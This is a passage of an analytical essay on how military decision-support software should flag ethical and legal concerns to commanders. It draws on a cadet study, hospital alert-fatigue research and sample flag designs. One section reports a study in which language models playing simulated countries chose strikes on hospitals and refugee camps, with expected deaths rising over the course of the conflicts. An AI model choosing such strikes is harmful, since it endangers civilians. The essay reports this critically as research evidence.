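| How evenly the variation divides between scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| How far that division differs from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| How the two scores compare in information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

Scenario 2 ranks first only with the weights in the middle row. Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement, since that row uses an expert's estimate. But the expert estimated how the variation would divide between the scenarios, and gave no opinion on how much proportionality matters. Proportionality received a weight of 0.93 because the expert's estimate for it was further from the simulation's result.

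The other two methods also have problems. With only two scores, the formula behind the last row always gives them equal weight. The formula behind the first row gives a score more weight when its variation is similar in both scenarios. But Akay and colleagues argue that such a score should get less weight because it doesn't help to tell the scenarios apart. Reversing the formula to match their argument gives weights of about 0.38 and 0.62, and Scenario 2 comes first.

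They also suggest giving casualties less weight if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for a ranking, because a harm that is equally bad in every option doesn't help to choose between them, but it may still be the best reason to reject them all. Akay and colleagues reply to the general worry by saying that the commander will already have built each aim's importance into the scale of its scores. If so, a commander who only picks from the final options would miss the most important ethical judgement, as with the fleet positions.

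### Estimating harm and judging it

The law gives some guidance on what a commander may delegate. Devitt notes that commanders must judge for themselves whether an attack is proportionate, and that international courts measure their judgement against that of a "reasonable military commander". Dorsey accepts that software can combine satellite images with intelligence reports, find patterns of movement and contribute to estimates of damage. She also accepts that it may sometimes help forces avoid breaking the law. She worries about how commanders will use those estimates, specifically that they will treat proportionality as a calculation.

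In the example of the warehouse with the rockets, software can estimate how many people sleep in the nearby houses and how far fragments would travel, and somebody might later compare those estimates with what happened. The software can also list the airfields within range of the rockets, but the value of destroying the rockets this week depends on what the commander plans to do from those airfields. Dorsey wants a person to decide whether four expected deaths would be excessive.

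By this standard, Athena AI can properly report that somebody is waving a white flag. Setting a limit on expected deaths in advance is also proper, provided that commanders still judge the strikes that fall below it. A score labelled "proportionality" goes too far, because it suggests that the software has already settled a question the commander must decide.

Even an estimate of harm involves some judgement. If a programmer counts only deaths, a strike that would wound thirty people and destroy a bakery can appear almost harmless. A commander who delegates the estimate therefore needs to know what it includes.

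### Losing the habit of judgement

The virtue-ethics objection would apply even if every estimate were right. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle thought people develop character by practice, and become brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argue that deferring to a machine is also practice. An officer who defers every day develops a habit of not deliberating, even if the machine's advice is accurate and less biased than the officer's own judgment, and they call the result moral deskilling.

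The argument is about AI recommendations in general, but it applies especially well to ethical flags, because noticing what matters is part of practical wisdom. An officer whose software has always highlighted clinics may stop looking for them. Ringquist and Thompson point out that commanders will sometimes have to plan without AI, and an enemy who can jam a network could choose when that happens.

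Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no measurements of deskilling. The flight-simulator experiments also didn't test whether people became worse at noticing things after the aid was gone. Researchers could test this by training two staffs for several months, one with flags and one without, then removing the flags and comparing what each staff noticed.

Flags could help officers overall even if they cause some deskilling. Suppose officers with flags notice 90 of every 100 clinics near a target, officers who have never used flags notice 70, and officers who have come to depend on flags notice only 50 when the network fails. If the network fails for a tenth of targets, officers with flags still notice 86 in 100 overall. They would do worse than officers who have never used flags only if the network failed for more than half of targets. These numbers are invented, and they cover only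 what officers notice. Ringquist and Thompson could reply that officers also become worse at deciding what to do about a clinic, which might happen even while the network is working.

Flags might also develop officers' judgement instead of weakening it. An officer who overlooks a clinic learns nothing from the mistake unless somebody points it out. In a training exercise, officers could list their own concerns about a target before the software shows its list, and then discuss anything they missed. This would let them practise without putting civilians at risk, as switching off useful warnings in war would.

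Ringquist and Thompson say that people who routinely ignore tools that could improve their decisions may lack the virtue of prudence, and they recommend training staffs both with and without AI. They therefore disagree with the developers of Athena AI less than it first appears. They could accept an alert about a white flag, as long as officers keep practising how to look for one and decide what it means.

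### What cadets did with moral advice

Whether a machine's moral advice changes officers' judgement is partly an empirical question. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, who were taking a course in military strategy. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with a randomly assigned adviser, either a humanoid robot (41 cadets) or a human (21 cadets). The adviser helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats.

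At the end, the cadets answered a question about an imaginary war. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about 4 million), with three compromises in between. After each cadet answered, the adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. The cadet answered again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, although more soldiers would die, and the cadet gave a final answer.

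| | Robot adviser | Human adviser | All cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Changed their answer after advice to minimise total deaths | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) | 30 (48%) |
| Changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 28 of 30 |

Moral advice from a machine appears to have considerable influence. Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people can. They also describe a "moral rebound", in which cadets reasserted their own values after being led away from them. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first answer.

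That interpretation is uncertain because every cadet heard the advice in the same order. The case for minimising total deaths came first, but the typical cadet had begun closer to protecting civilians, so the second piece of advice favoured the position closer to where most of them had started. Cadets would therefore have moved in the same direction whether they were returning to their own values or following the latest advice. Giving half of them the advice in the opposite order would have helped to separate the two explanations.

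The published totals suggest that the second piece of advice had its own influence. Nineteen cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they were at the start, and only one ended up less so. A pure rebound would have returned them to their first answer and no further. Tossell and colleagues say that the 14 cadets who changed at first and never returned to their original answer had integrated the new advice. But 34 cadets changed after the second piece, all towards protecting civilians. Six of them had not moved before, so the other 13 of the 19 who finished more protective came from the group of 14. If the 14 kept anything from the advice, it was mostly from the second piece.

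The study also lacked a group that answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their minds because they had longer to think, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. These effects probably don't explain most of the changes, because they would likely have shifted answers in both directions, and every change after the second piece of advice went the way the adviser had recommended.

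The study had too few cadets to establish that the robot and the human were equally persuasive. The rates of change differed by only one percentage point, but the margin of error is about 25 points in either direction. The study also can't establish whether the three months together mattered, because no cadets received the advice from a stranger. One cadet with a human adviser wrote that they couldn't remember who the adviser was.

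The cadets' explanations changed along with the advice. In the robot group, 49 per cent mentioned saving the most lives after the first piece of advice and 22 per cent after the second, while mentions of protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Explicit statements of deference never exceeded 8 per cent of responses. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how the cadets weighed the considerations, and that the cadets weren't simply obeying it. The explanations can't prove this, because someone who has followed advice can easily repeat the reason given with it.

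Some cadets resisted the advice. One wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. The advice moved another towards options with fewer total deaths, but this cadet stopped before the last one, because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

### Facts, questions and recommendations

The adviser gave the cadets no new facts, since the options already showed how many people would die. It changed their answers by drawing attention to one consideration at a time. That can be proper, because good human advisers also remind commanders of things they have neglected. Devitt cites John Stuart Mill's view that people can take advice and still make their own decisions, as long as they apply their own reason to the advice. The central disagreement about flags is whether commanders would do that or would tend to favour whichever consideration appeared last on the screen.

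Whether the machine should raise ethical questions may depend on what the flag contains. For the warehouse strike, a flag could contain a fact, a question or a recommended decision.

| What the flag does | Example | What it leaves to the commander | How it could steer the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a fact | "There is a clinic 80 metres from the target. The latest image is 19 days old." | Deciding whether the fact matters and what to do | By showing some relevant facts and omitting others |
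| Asks a question | "What military advantage would justify four expected deaths?" | Finding and defending an answer | By asking about one side of the choice only |
| Recommends a decision | "Do not strike." | Accepting or rejecting the recommendation | By offering a conclusion that is easy to adopt |

A factual flag is the easiest to defend because somebody can check whether a flagged clinic is there, and the commander still has to decide what its presence means. But a system that always flags clinics and never flags the people the targeted rockets would kill if they weren't destroyed could influence decisions without stating anything false. Choosing which facts to flag is therefore also an ethical decision, which commanders and lawyers could make openly in advance.

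A question suits the virtue-ethics view best, because the commander must do the reasoning. It can also reveal a problem that sensors would not detect, such as a strike whose military advantage nobody can explain. But questions can be loaded. "Have you considered the civilians next door?" suggests a different answer from "Have you considered the crews who will die if you wait?" If a question appears before every strike, commanders may also start answering it without much thought, leaving a record that suggests more deliberation than took place.

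A recommendation requires less thought from a hurried commander than a stated fact or a question, so it carries the greatest risk of replacing the commander's judgement. The cadets received recommendations, so we can learn little from their changes of mind about flags that state facts or ask questions. Recommending restraint is reasonable when the law leaves nothing to weigh. Nobody may attack a person who has surrendered, whatever the military advantage, so "do not attack" follows if the identification is right. The presence of a clinic does not by itself rule out an attack, because the commander must still weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

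Athena AI's alerts combine a detection with a legal conclusion. A classifier may detect a protected symbol on a building, but the building's legal status also depends on how people are using it, as with a school that soldiers have occupied. "Not a permissible target" is therefore a legal judgement that the image alone may not support, while "Protected symbol on the roof" would report only what the software detected. The stronger wording may save lives when the operator has only seconds, but it could also teach operators to rely on the software for legal judgements.

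Researchers could compare these flags by giving officers the same cases with a factual flag, a question, a recommendation or nothing, and including some cases in which the flag concerned something trivial. If a type of flag changed decisions almost as often when the issue was trivial as when it was important, that would suggest it was steering officers rather than informing them.

The same researchers could test whether the order of moral advice affects officers' decisions. Half the officers would read the case for protecting civilians before the case for protecting soldiers, and the rest would read them in reverse order. Officers who had weighed both cases carefully should reach similar answers in either order. If 65 per cent chose to protect civilians when that case came last, and 50 per cent when it came first, the 15-point gap would measure the effect of the order. Detecting a gap of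 that size reliably would take about 170 officers in each group, far more than took part in the cadet study.

Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values at the same time. This could reduce the influence of whichever consideration comes last, although they did not test it. A flag on the warehouse would show both the clinic and the airfields under fire, and the commander would have to decide between them.

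## How to present a flagged decision without overwhelming the commander

A commander needs several minutes to consider a flag that puts the clinic and the airfields side by side, so the staff can't attach one to every target. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 20 of them raise a real ethical or legal concern. A sensitive detector catches 90 per cent of the real concerns and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other recommendations, while a selective detector catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent.

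| | Sensitive detector | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|
| Real concerns flagged | 18 | 16 |
| Real concerns missed | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms | 98 | About 20 |
| Total flags | 116 | About 36 |
| Share of flags that are real | 16% | 45% |
| Reading time at five minutes each | 9 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours |

The sensitive detector catches two more concerns but produces 80 more flags, so each extra concern takes more than three hours of reading to find. A staff might gladly spend that time to avoid bombing a clinic, but the comparison assumes that officers read the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. If they recognise 90 per cent of the real concerns among the selective detector's flags, they will act on about 14. To match that with the sensitive detector, they would have to recognise 80 per cent of its real concerns, even though five in six of its flags are false alarms.

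False alarms make up a larger share of the flags as real concerns become rarer. If careful planning reduced the 20 concerns to 2, the selective detector would still produce about 20 false alarms and catch one or two real concerns. Officers who saw that list could easily conclude that the detector was useless and develop alert fatigue, dismissing flags without reading them.

### What hospitals have learned from drug alerts

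Hospitals have long had this problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. Doctors override most alerts about interactions between drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which combined 16 studies, reports an override rate of 90 per cent. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, reports 79.8 per cent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent.

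Overriding an irrelevant alert is the right response, so these rates don't prove that doctors have stopped reading. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. At a large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 "very severe" alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change or other action in only 3.2 per cent of cases. One combination of blood thinners accounted for almost half of the alerts, so improving a single rule might have removed a large share of them.

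Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that explained how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an established baseline. They also warn that making alerts more specific can cause dangerous misses, and may not help if fatigue wasn't the problem. For example, if officers dismissed flags about old photographs because the wording didn't explain why the date matters, showing them fewer such flags wouldn't fix the wording.

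Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts itself matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts, which could explain some of the difference. If officers respond similarly, even the selective detector's 36 flags would be too many for one person in a shift.

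Alerts often change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Only 11 examined patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and journals may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

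### Severity and interruption

Many hospitals sort alerts into tiers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 flags from a year of prescriptions at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flags | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
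| Warning | Revise the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The mandatory level blocks the prescription by design, so its 96.91 per cent mostly reflects the block and is weak evidence that doctors take severe alerts more seriously. The type of problem also made a large difference. Flags about dose or frequency stopped 67.8 per cent of prescriptions, while flags about whether the drug suited the condition stopped only 1.7 per cent. A doctor can fix a wrong dose by changing a number, but may have chosen an unusual drug on purpose.

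The same caution applies to a comparison in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*. It cites a study by Paterno and colleagues in which doctors accepted the most severe alerts 100 per cent of the time where the hospital used tiers, but 34 per cent where it didn't. The rate may have been exactly 100 per cent because the top tier left doctors no choice.

The reminders in Shanghai made up 42 per cent of all flags and stopped 517 prescriptions. Some doctors may have read a reminder and reasonably carried on, but a commander who received that many flags and changed so few decisions would probably want them displayed less prominently. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system in which an alert interrupts the doctor only when the advice is to stop or avoid a drug or change its dose.

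Doctors must respond to an interruptive alert before they can continue, while a passive alert only appears on the screen. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff responded much more to interruptive alerts. Postponing an interruptive alert didn't save them time, partly because it came back. In Bell and colleagues' review, interruptive alerts improved prescribing in eight of 12 randomised trials. All four studies of passive alerts alone reported improvements, but none was randomised.

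Blocking a decision can also cause harm. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. The alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed the antibiotic immediately, and the trial ended early.

### From the ward to the command post

When real concerns are rare, false alarms can outnumber them in command posts just as in hospitals, and officers have no more attention to spare than doctors do. The comparison is weaker in several other respects.

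Drug software can draw on a list of combinations known to be dangerous. A military program can similarly use a list of protected sites, but no list shows whether four expected deaths are excessive. The hospital evidence therefore applies best to flags that report facts.

A commander can't undo a strike, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert can often monitor the patient and change the drug later. That is a reason to accept more false alarms than a hospital would, up to the point where officers stop reading the alerts properly. Unlike a hospital, which can find out what happened to patients after an override, a military force may never learn who was in a building it struck.

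Most drug alerts concern harm to the patient who will take the drug, whereas a flag that leads a commander to postpone a strike may protect people near the warehouse while endangering people on the airfields. Finally, an enemy may set off flags deliberately, which nobody is trying to do with a hospital's alerts. An enemy who learns that clinics trigger flags can park rocket launchers beside them, or stage enough suspicious scenes to overwhelm the staff who read the flags.

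### Whether language models could find the concerns

The detectors' catch rates and false-alarm rates in the opening example are invented, and a force would need real ones. Simple rules can check a target against a list, but a large language model might also detect two conflicting reports in the target folder about who uses the building.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested what such models do in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing an airbase or a hospital. A simulation could therefore include up to 252 actions, and each model completed 30 simulations.

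| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Share of 252 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.4% |

The models also became more destructive as the conflicts went on. Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on past attacks. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

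These results are a good reason not to let such a model choose targets unsupervised, but they don't measure how well it would detect a legal problem in someone else's plan. The list described the targets plainly, with entries such as "Civilian Hospital" and "Refugee Camp", so a model that chose one may have identified it as protected and selected it anyway. The written reasoning that Drinkall collected from the models for later research could help distinguish a failure to recognise the rule from a failure to apply it. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the newer models may behave differently.

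Lawyers could test how well a model detects problems by planting known ones in realistic plans, then counting how many it finds and how many sound plans it wrongly flags. Twenty planted problems would be too few, because a model that found 18 of them might have a true catch rate from about 70 to 97 per cent. Finding 180 of 200 would narrow that range to about 85 to 94 per cent. The model that flags problems should not be the one that wrote the plans, because a model may miss the same problem in both roles.

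### Who sees a flag, and when

Only some of the design choices for military flags have any military evidence behind them. The others borrow from hospitals or rest on reasoning.

| Design choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Show the evidence for and against an assessment together | The TADMUS simulator study, which tested a whole display and not this part of it separately |
| Show competing values together | A recommendation from the cadet study, which nobody tested there |
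| Don't treat a click as proof of thought | Partly an experiment that included officers at a military graduate school, and partly hospital records |
| Send flags to analysts and lawyers first | Analogy with hospital pharmacists, and existing targeting practice |
| Interrupt only for the most serious flags | Analogy with hospitals |
| Stop the process in very few cases | Analogy with hospitals |
| List what the software did not check | Analogy with hospitals and the flight-simulator experiment on students |

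Sending every flag straight to the commander wastes the time of the person who has the least to spare. At one hospital, pharmacists reviewed the software's alerts and decided which ones to raise with doctors. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* reports 4,564 alerts, from which the pharmacists produced 1,070 pieces of advice. Doctors accepted 65 per cent of that advice, and 71.2 per cent of the advice arising from critical alerts. Acceptance rose from 61.5 to 72.2 per cent after the hospital added drug dose levels to the software. These rates are probably higher than they would be for raw alerts, because the pharmacists had removed the alerts they thought irrelevant and because doctors may find it harder to ignore a colleague than a pop-up.

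In a targeting staff, an analyst could resolve questions of fact, such as whether the clinic is still open. The legal adviser would handle questions about the building's legal status, and the commander would choose between competing duties. Suppose an analyst spends three hours on the selective detector's 36 flags and dismisses 18 of the 20 false alarms, but also mistakenly dismisses one of the 16 real concerns. The commander can then read the remaining 17 flags, 15 of them real, in less than an hour and a half. However, the staff now miss five real concerns instead of four.

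The analyst has also become another filter between the commander and the options, which is the danger Talbert described in software. Analysts may hesitate to send up a flag that would delay an operation the commander clearly wants. Commanders could reduce this danger by reading a few dismissed flags each week, and by forbidding analysts to dismiss a factually correct flag merely because they think the harm is acceptable, which is for the commander to judge.

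Flags also need to arrive when the recipient can act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes hospital alerts that did not. One appeared when doctors began reviewing a patient's drugs before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another prompted outpatient doctors to check a hospital patient's drugs when they had only opened the patient's record.

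For the warehouse, the analyst should see a flag about the old photograph during target development, when there is still time to request a new photograph. The flag about expected deaths should appear with the damage estimate, before the commander's briefing. During the mission, the crew should receive a flag only if something has changed, such as people arriving at the clinic. Repeating the commander's flags at that point would distract the crew without adding information.

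Less serious matters can wait until somebody asks for them. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes software that shows many of its alerts when the doctor presses a check button, rather than during prescribing. Most of the alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. A similar button would suit an analyst with time to review minor concerns, but it would be unsuitable for signs of surrender, which could be missed if nobody thought to check.

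### Which flags stop the process

A flag should stop the process when proceeding would break a clear rule and somebody can quickly check whether the rule applies. Examples are a target that is still on the no-strike list and an estimate of civilian deaths above the limit the commander may approve. A detected white flag should hold the attack until a person has looked. An estimate just below the limit should interrupt the commander without blocking the decision.

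Someone must be able to release even a well-chosen stop. The four patients waiting for the antibiotic needed someone who could do that immediately, and a ship under missile attack may have only seconds. The force should therefore name the person who can release each stop and decide in advance what happens if nobody answers.

In Shanghai, if a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, the system sent it to a pharmacist if one was online, and issued it if the pharmacist didn't reply within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions. They ran out of time on 295 of those, about a fifth, and the hospital issued 221 of them. The Patriot crews' ten-second veto also treated silence as approval. A planned strike on a building should wait if the commander doesn't respond, because the building will probably still be there in an hour. When a missile is incoming,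 waiting may kill the crew, so commanders might reasonably choose to have silence count as approval.

### Uncertainty, competing values and the click

*AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* is a fictional case study from a training tool created with the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In it, a commander follows an AI recommendation to attack that was based on flawed data about where civilians are moving. The case study recommends that such a system highlight its uncertainties, flag ethical concerns and present other courses of action. The system might also require further validation before recommending an airstrike. These proposals are sensible, but nobody tested them.

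A display should show why the software is uncertain, because a percentage alone gives an officer nothing to investigate. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a sensor manufacturer and a German research institute, includes mock-ups of a submarine's periscope display. In one, the software can't decide whether a vessel is military or civilian. A heat map shows that a harpoon on the deck has raised the score for "military", and the operator can then recognise the vessel as a fishing boat. The example is only an illustration, and its designers chose a case in which the explanation revealed the error. Still, it suggests that a flag should state the doubtful fact, followed by the reason for the doubt.

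Uncertainty about facts should appear next to the values it affects. If the clinic's night-time use is unknown, a commander needs to see that beside the estimate of civilian deaths and the danger to the airfields. If this uncertainty appears on a separate screen, the commander may weigh four deaths against the rockets without realising that there could be nine.

Many systems ask the commander to respond to a flag with a click or a reason, but a reason doesn't necessarily show much thought. At a Saudi hospital, the most common reason for overriding a drug interaction alert was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33 per cent (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Doctors may have planned to monitor the patient, or they may have chosen that option to close the window. O'Sullivan and colleagues found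 that such reasons give little insight into alert fatigue.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* interprets similar records more favorably. Doctors who overrode advice about blood pressure often chose menu options saying they would repeat the measurement or discuss it with the patient, which suggests that they had understood the advice. That is plausible, but checking whether they repeated the measurement would provide better evidence than their menu choices.

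Writing a reason doesn't seem to have led many doctors in Shanghai to change their decisions either. Only 3.06 per cent of prescriptions were stopped where doctors documented a reason, compared with 40.87 per cent where they didn't. This is partly because doctors kept a prescription after a warning by writing a reason. Humr and Canan's "agree" button also didn't make people more critical of the AI.

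A better response would include something that is hard to supply without examining the case. The commander could name the deciding fact, such as "rockets in range of tonight's flights" or "new image shows clinic closed". Response times can also reveal some flags that were dismissed unread. A 60-word flag takes about 15 seconds to read, so a commander who dismisses it after two seconds hasn't read it. A one-minute delay doesn't show that the commander read it carefully, since they may have been interrupted.

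### When no flag appears

The Shanghai study shows why a missing alert doesn't mean that there is no problem. In the first three months of 2024, the software flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of the nasal spray mometasone. On 15 April pharmacists revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Doctors had almost certainly been prescribing similar doses before, but the old rule was inadequate and missed them.

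With the selective detector, an unflagged recommendation is safer than average. Of the 964 recommendations it doesn't flag, four (about 0.4 per cent) raise a real concern, compared with 2 per cent of all 1,000. But this applies only to the kinds of concern the detector can find. If its designers never included merchant ships, it won't flag a plan for abandoning them.

Suppose a staff would notice 12 of the 20 concerns without a detector. The detector covers only half the kinds of concern, which account for 10 of the 20, and it catches 8 of those. If the staff rely on it and stop looking, they find only those 8, which is 4 fewer than without it. If they keep looking as carefully as before, they also notice 60 per cent of the 12 it misses, and find about 15 in total.

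The display should distinguish "checked, nothing found" from "not checked", since an empty space can mean either. It should show "not checked" whenever data are missing or the detector doesn't cover a subject. The list of unchecked matters has to be short and specific to the case, because officers will soon stop reading a standard paragraph that appears under every target.

### A flag for a strike

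The warehouse flag might look like this. All the details are invented.

| On the screen | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| **Decide by 21:40:** strike the warehouse, look again, or choose another option | The commander sees the choice and the time available first. "Look again" is a separate answer, so a request for information doesn't count as a refusal. |
| **Expected civilian deaths:** 4, range 1 to 9. Your approval limit: 5 | The range shows that the true number could exceed the limit, which a bare "4" would hide. |
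| **If not struck:** rockets here can reach two airfields in use tonight | The people the strike would protect belong beside the people it would endanger. |
| **Clinic 80 metres away:** latest image 19 days old, night use unknown | Somebody can check each of these facts, and the age of the image shows what to check first. |
| **Other options:** hit the lorries on the open road, with less danger to civilians but less certainty of stopping the rockets; new drone image in 40 minutes | The commander can't choose a less harmful target, or judge whether to wait, without knowing that these options exist. |
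| **Not checked:** whether anyone is sheltering in the warehouse | A missing warning about people inside would otherwise look like evidence that it was empty. |
| **Reviewed by:** analyst, 20:50; legal adviser, 21:05, who asks for a newer image | The commander knows who has looked and whom to call, and can see that the lawyer's review left a question open. |

The flag contains no proportionality score or recommended decision, for the reasons given in the debate about what a machine should raise. It also has no general reminder to consider civilians, because that would take up space on every flag without telling the commander anything about this warehouse.

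Seven lines may be too many for a commander with several targets to consider. The first three contain the choice, its deadline and what is at stake on each side, so a smaller display could show only those and reveal the rest on request. But a hurried commander might not ask for the rest and would then miss the lorries on the open road. If the analyst has found a clearly less harmful option, it should move into the first three lines.

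### A flag for a ship movement

The recommendation to move two frigates from the shipping lane to the carrier needs a different flag, because it involves no attack and far fewer of the dangers can be measured.

| On the screen | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| **Decide by 22:00:** moving two frigates to the carrier leaves six merchant ships without an escort from 02:00 to 14:00 | The admiral sees the consequence along with the order. After 22:00 the frigates could not return in time. |
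| **Carrier:** better protected against submarines. **Merchant crews:** about 130 people, less protected | Both sides appear together. There are no percentages, because nobody has a reliable model of what the enemy will do. |
| **The plan's score gives merchant crews no weight** | The admiral would otherwise assume that the ranking had already taken them into account. |
| **Assumes:** enemy submarines stay north of the strait; last contact 31 hours ago | The staff can look for newer evidence before the ships move, and the admiral knows what would overturn the plan. |
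| **Other options:** move one frigate, or hold the merchant ships in port for 12 hours | A compromise may have ranked too low to reach the screen. |
| **Not checked:** fishing boats and airliners near the frigates' new positions | The move may expose other civilians to danger, as the *Vincennes* case showed. |

This flag would go through the operations officer, who can confirm the times and ask the merchant ships whether they can wait. The flag doesn't need an opinion on proportionality, though a lawyer might still advise on any duty to protect the ships. The line about the score is probably the most valuable. The program can report a missing weight only if the software's designers have listed which groups of people ought to have one and recorded which groups the ranking includes.

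Nobody has tested either of these sample flags. A navy could test the second by giving half its staffs the flag and the other half only the plan's score, then asking each admiral what would happen to the merchant ships. The flag would have worked if the admirals who saw it knew the answer, even if they still moved both frigates.

### Logs and blame

A log of what appeared on each screen, and when, could settle some of the questions that remain after a disaster. For the strike on the school at Minab, it would show whether officers could see the age of the images and how long they took to decide.

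HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB treat logging as part of traceability, which they connect to responsibility for a wrong decision. Roberson and colleagues write that Athena AI's developers can trace every neural network to its training data, training settings and test results. Investigators would need that information too, because an update between strikes might have changed what the software flagged.

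Clicks are the easiest thing to log, and a log that records only clicks makes the last person in the chain look like the only one who made a decision. An entry might show that a captain opened a flag at 21:31:07 and approved the strike at 21:31:11. It would be fair to ask the captain about those four seconds, but the entry doesn't show that 40 other flags were waiting, that headquarters had halved the review staff, or that an engineer had turned off the warning about old images because officers complained about it.

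The British case study divides responsibility more widely. Developers answer for the system's accuracy and ethical integrity. The armed force answers for training, guidelines and a culture in which people question recommendations, while commanders remain ultimately accountable for their actions. To support that division, a log also has to record who set the detector's threshold, who dismissed a flag before it reached the commander, how many flags were waiting, and how many people were on duty to read them.

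Logging may also change how people behave. An officer who fears blame may send every flag to the commander, bringing back the overload that routing was meant to prevent. Another may avoid opening a flag so that no record shows what they knew. A force can discourage officers from leaving flags unopened by recording when it delivered each flag as well as when somebody opened it. Discouraging them from sending everything to the commander is harder, and probably depends on whether they have seen colleagues punished for dismissing a flag on reasonable grounds.

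Logs are also useful when nothing has gone wrong. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* describes a way to use doctors' activity in the records system to identify what they did after opening a passive alert. A military log could show whether an officer opened the newest photograph before approving a strike. A record of opening the photograph is better evidence of checking than a click on "acknowledged", although it doesn't prove that the officer studied it.

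Each month, lawyers could re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags to estimate how often officers dismissed them correctly. A lasting fall in that rate would be the sign of alert fatigue that Ray and colleagues recommend looking for. The quality of responses matters because an overall rate can fall for more than one reason. In Tang and colleagues' figures, the share of flagged prescriptions that the Shanghai system stopped fell from a peak of 40.48 per cent in May to 32.72 per cent by December. That overall share can't show whether doctors had grown tired of the alerts or the mix of problems had changed.

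Finding the concerns that a detector missed takes much more work. If there are four real concerns among 964 unflagged recommendations, a reviewer would have to examine about 240 of them, on average, to find one. At five minutes each, that would take 20 hours. Without this review, a force can only guess how many concerns its detector missed, although it can still count the false alarms.
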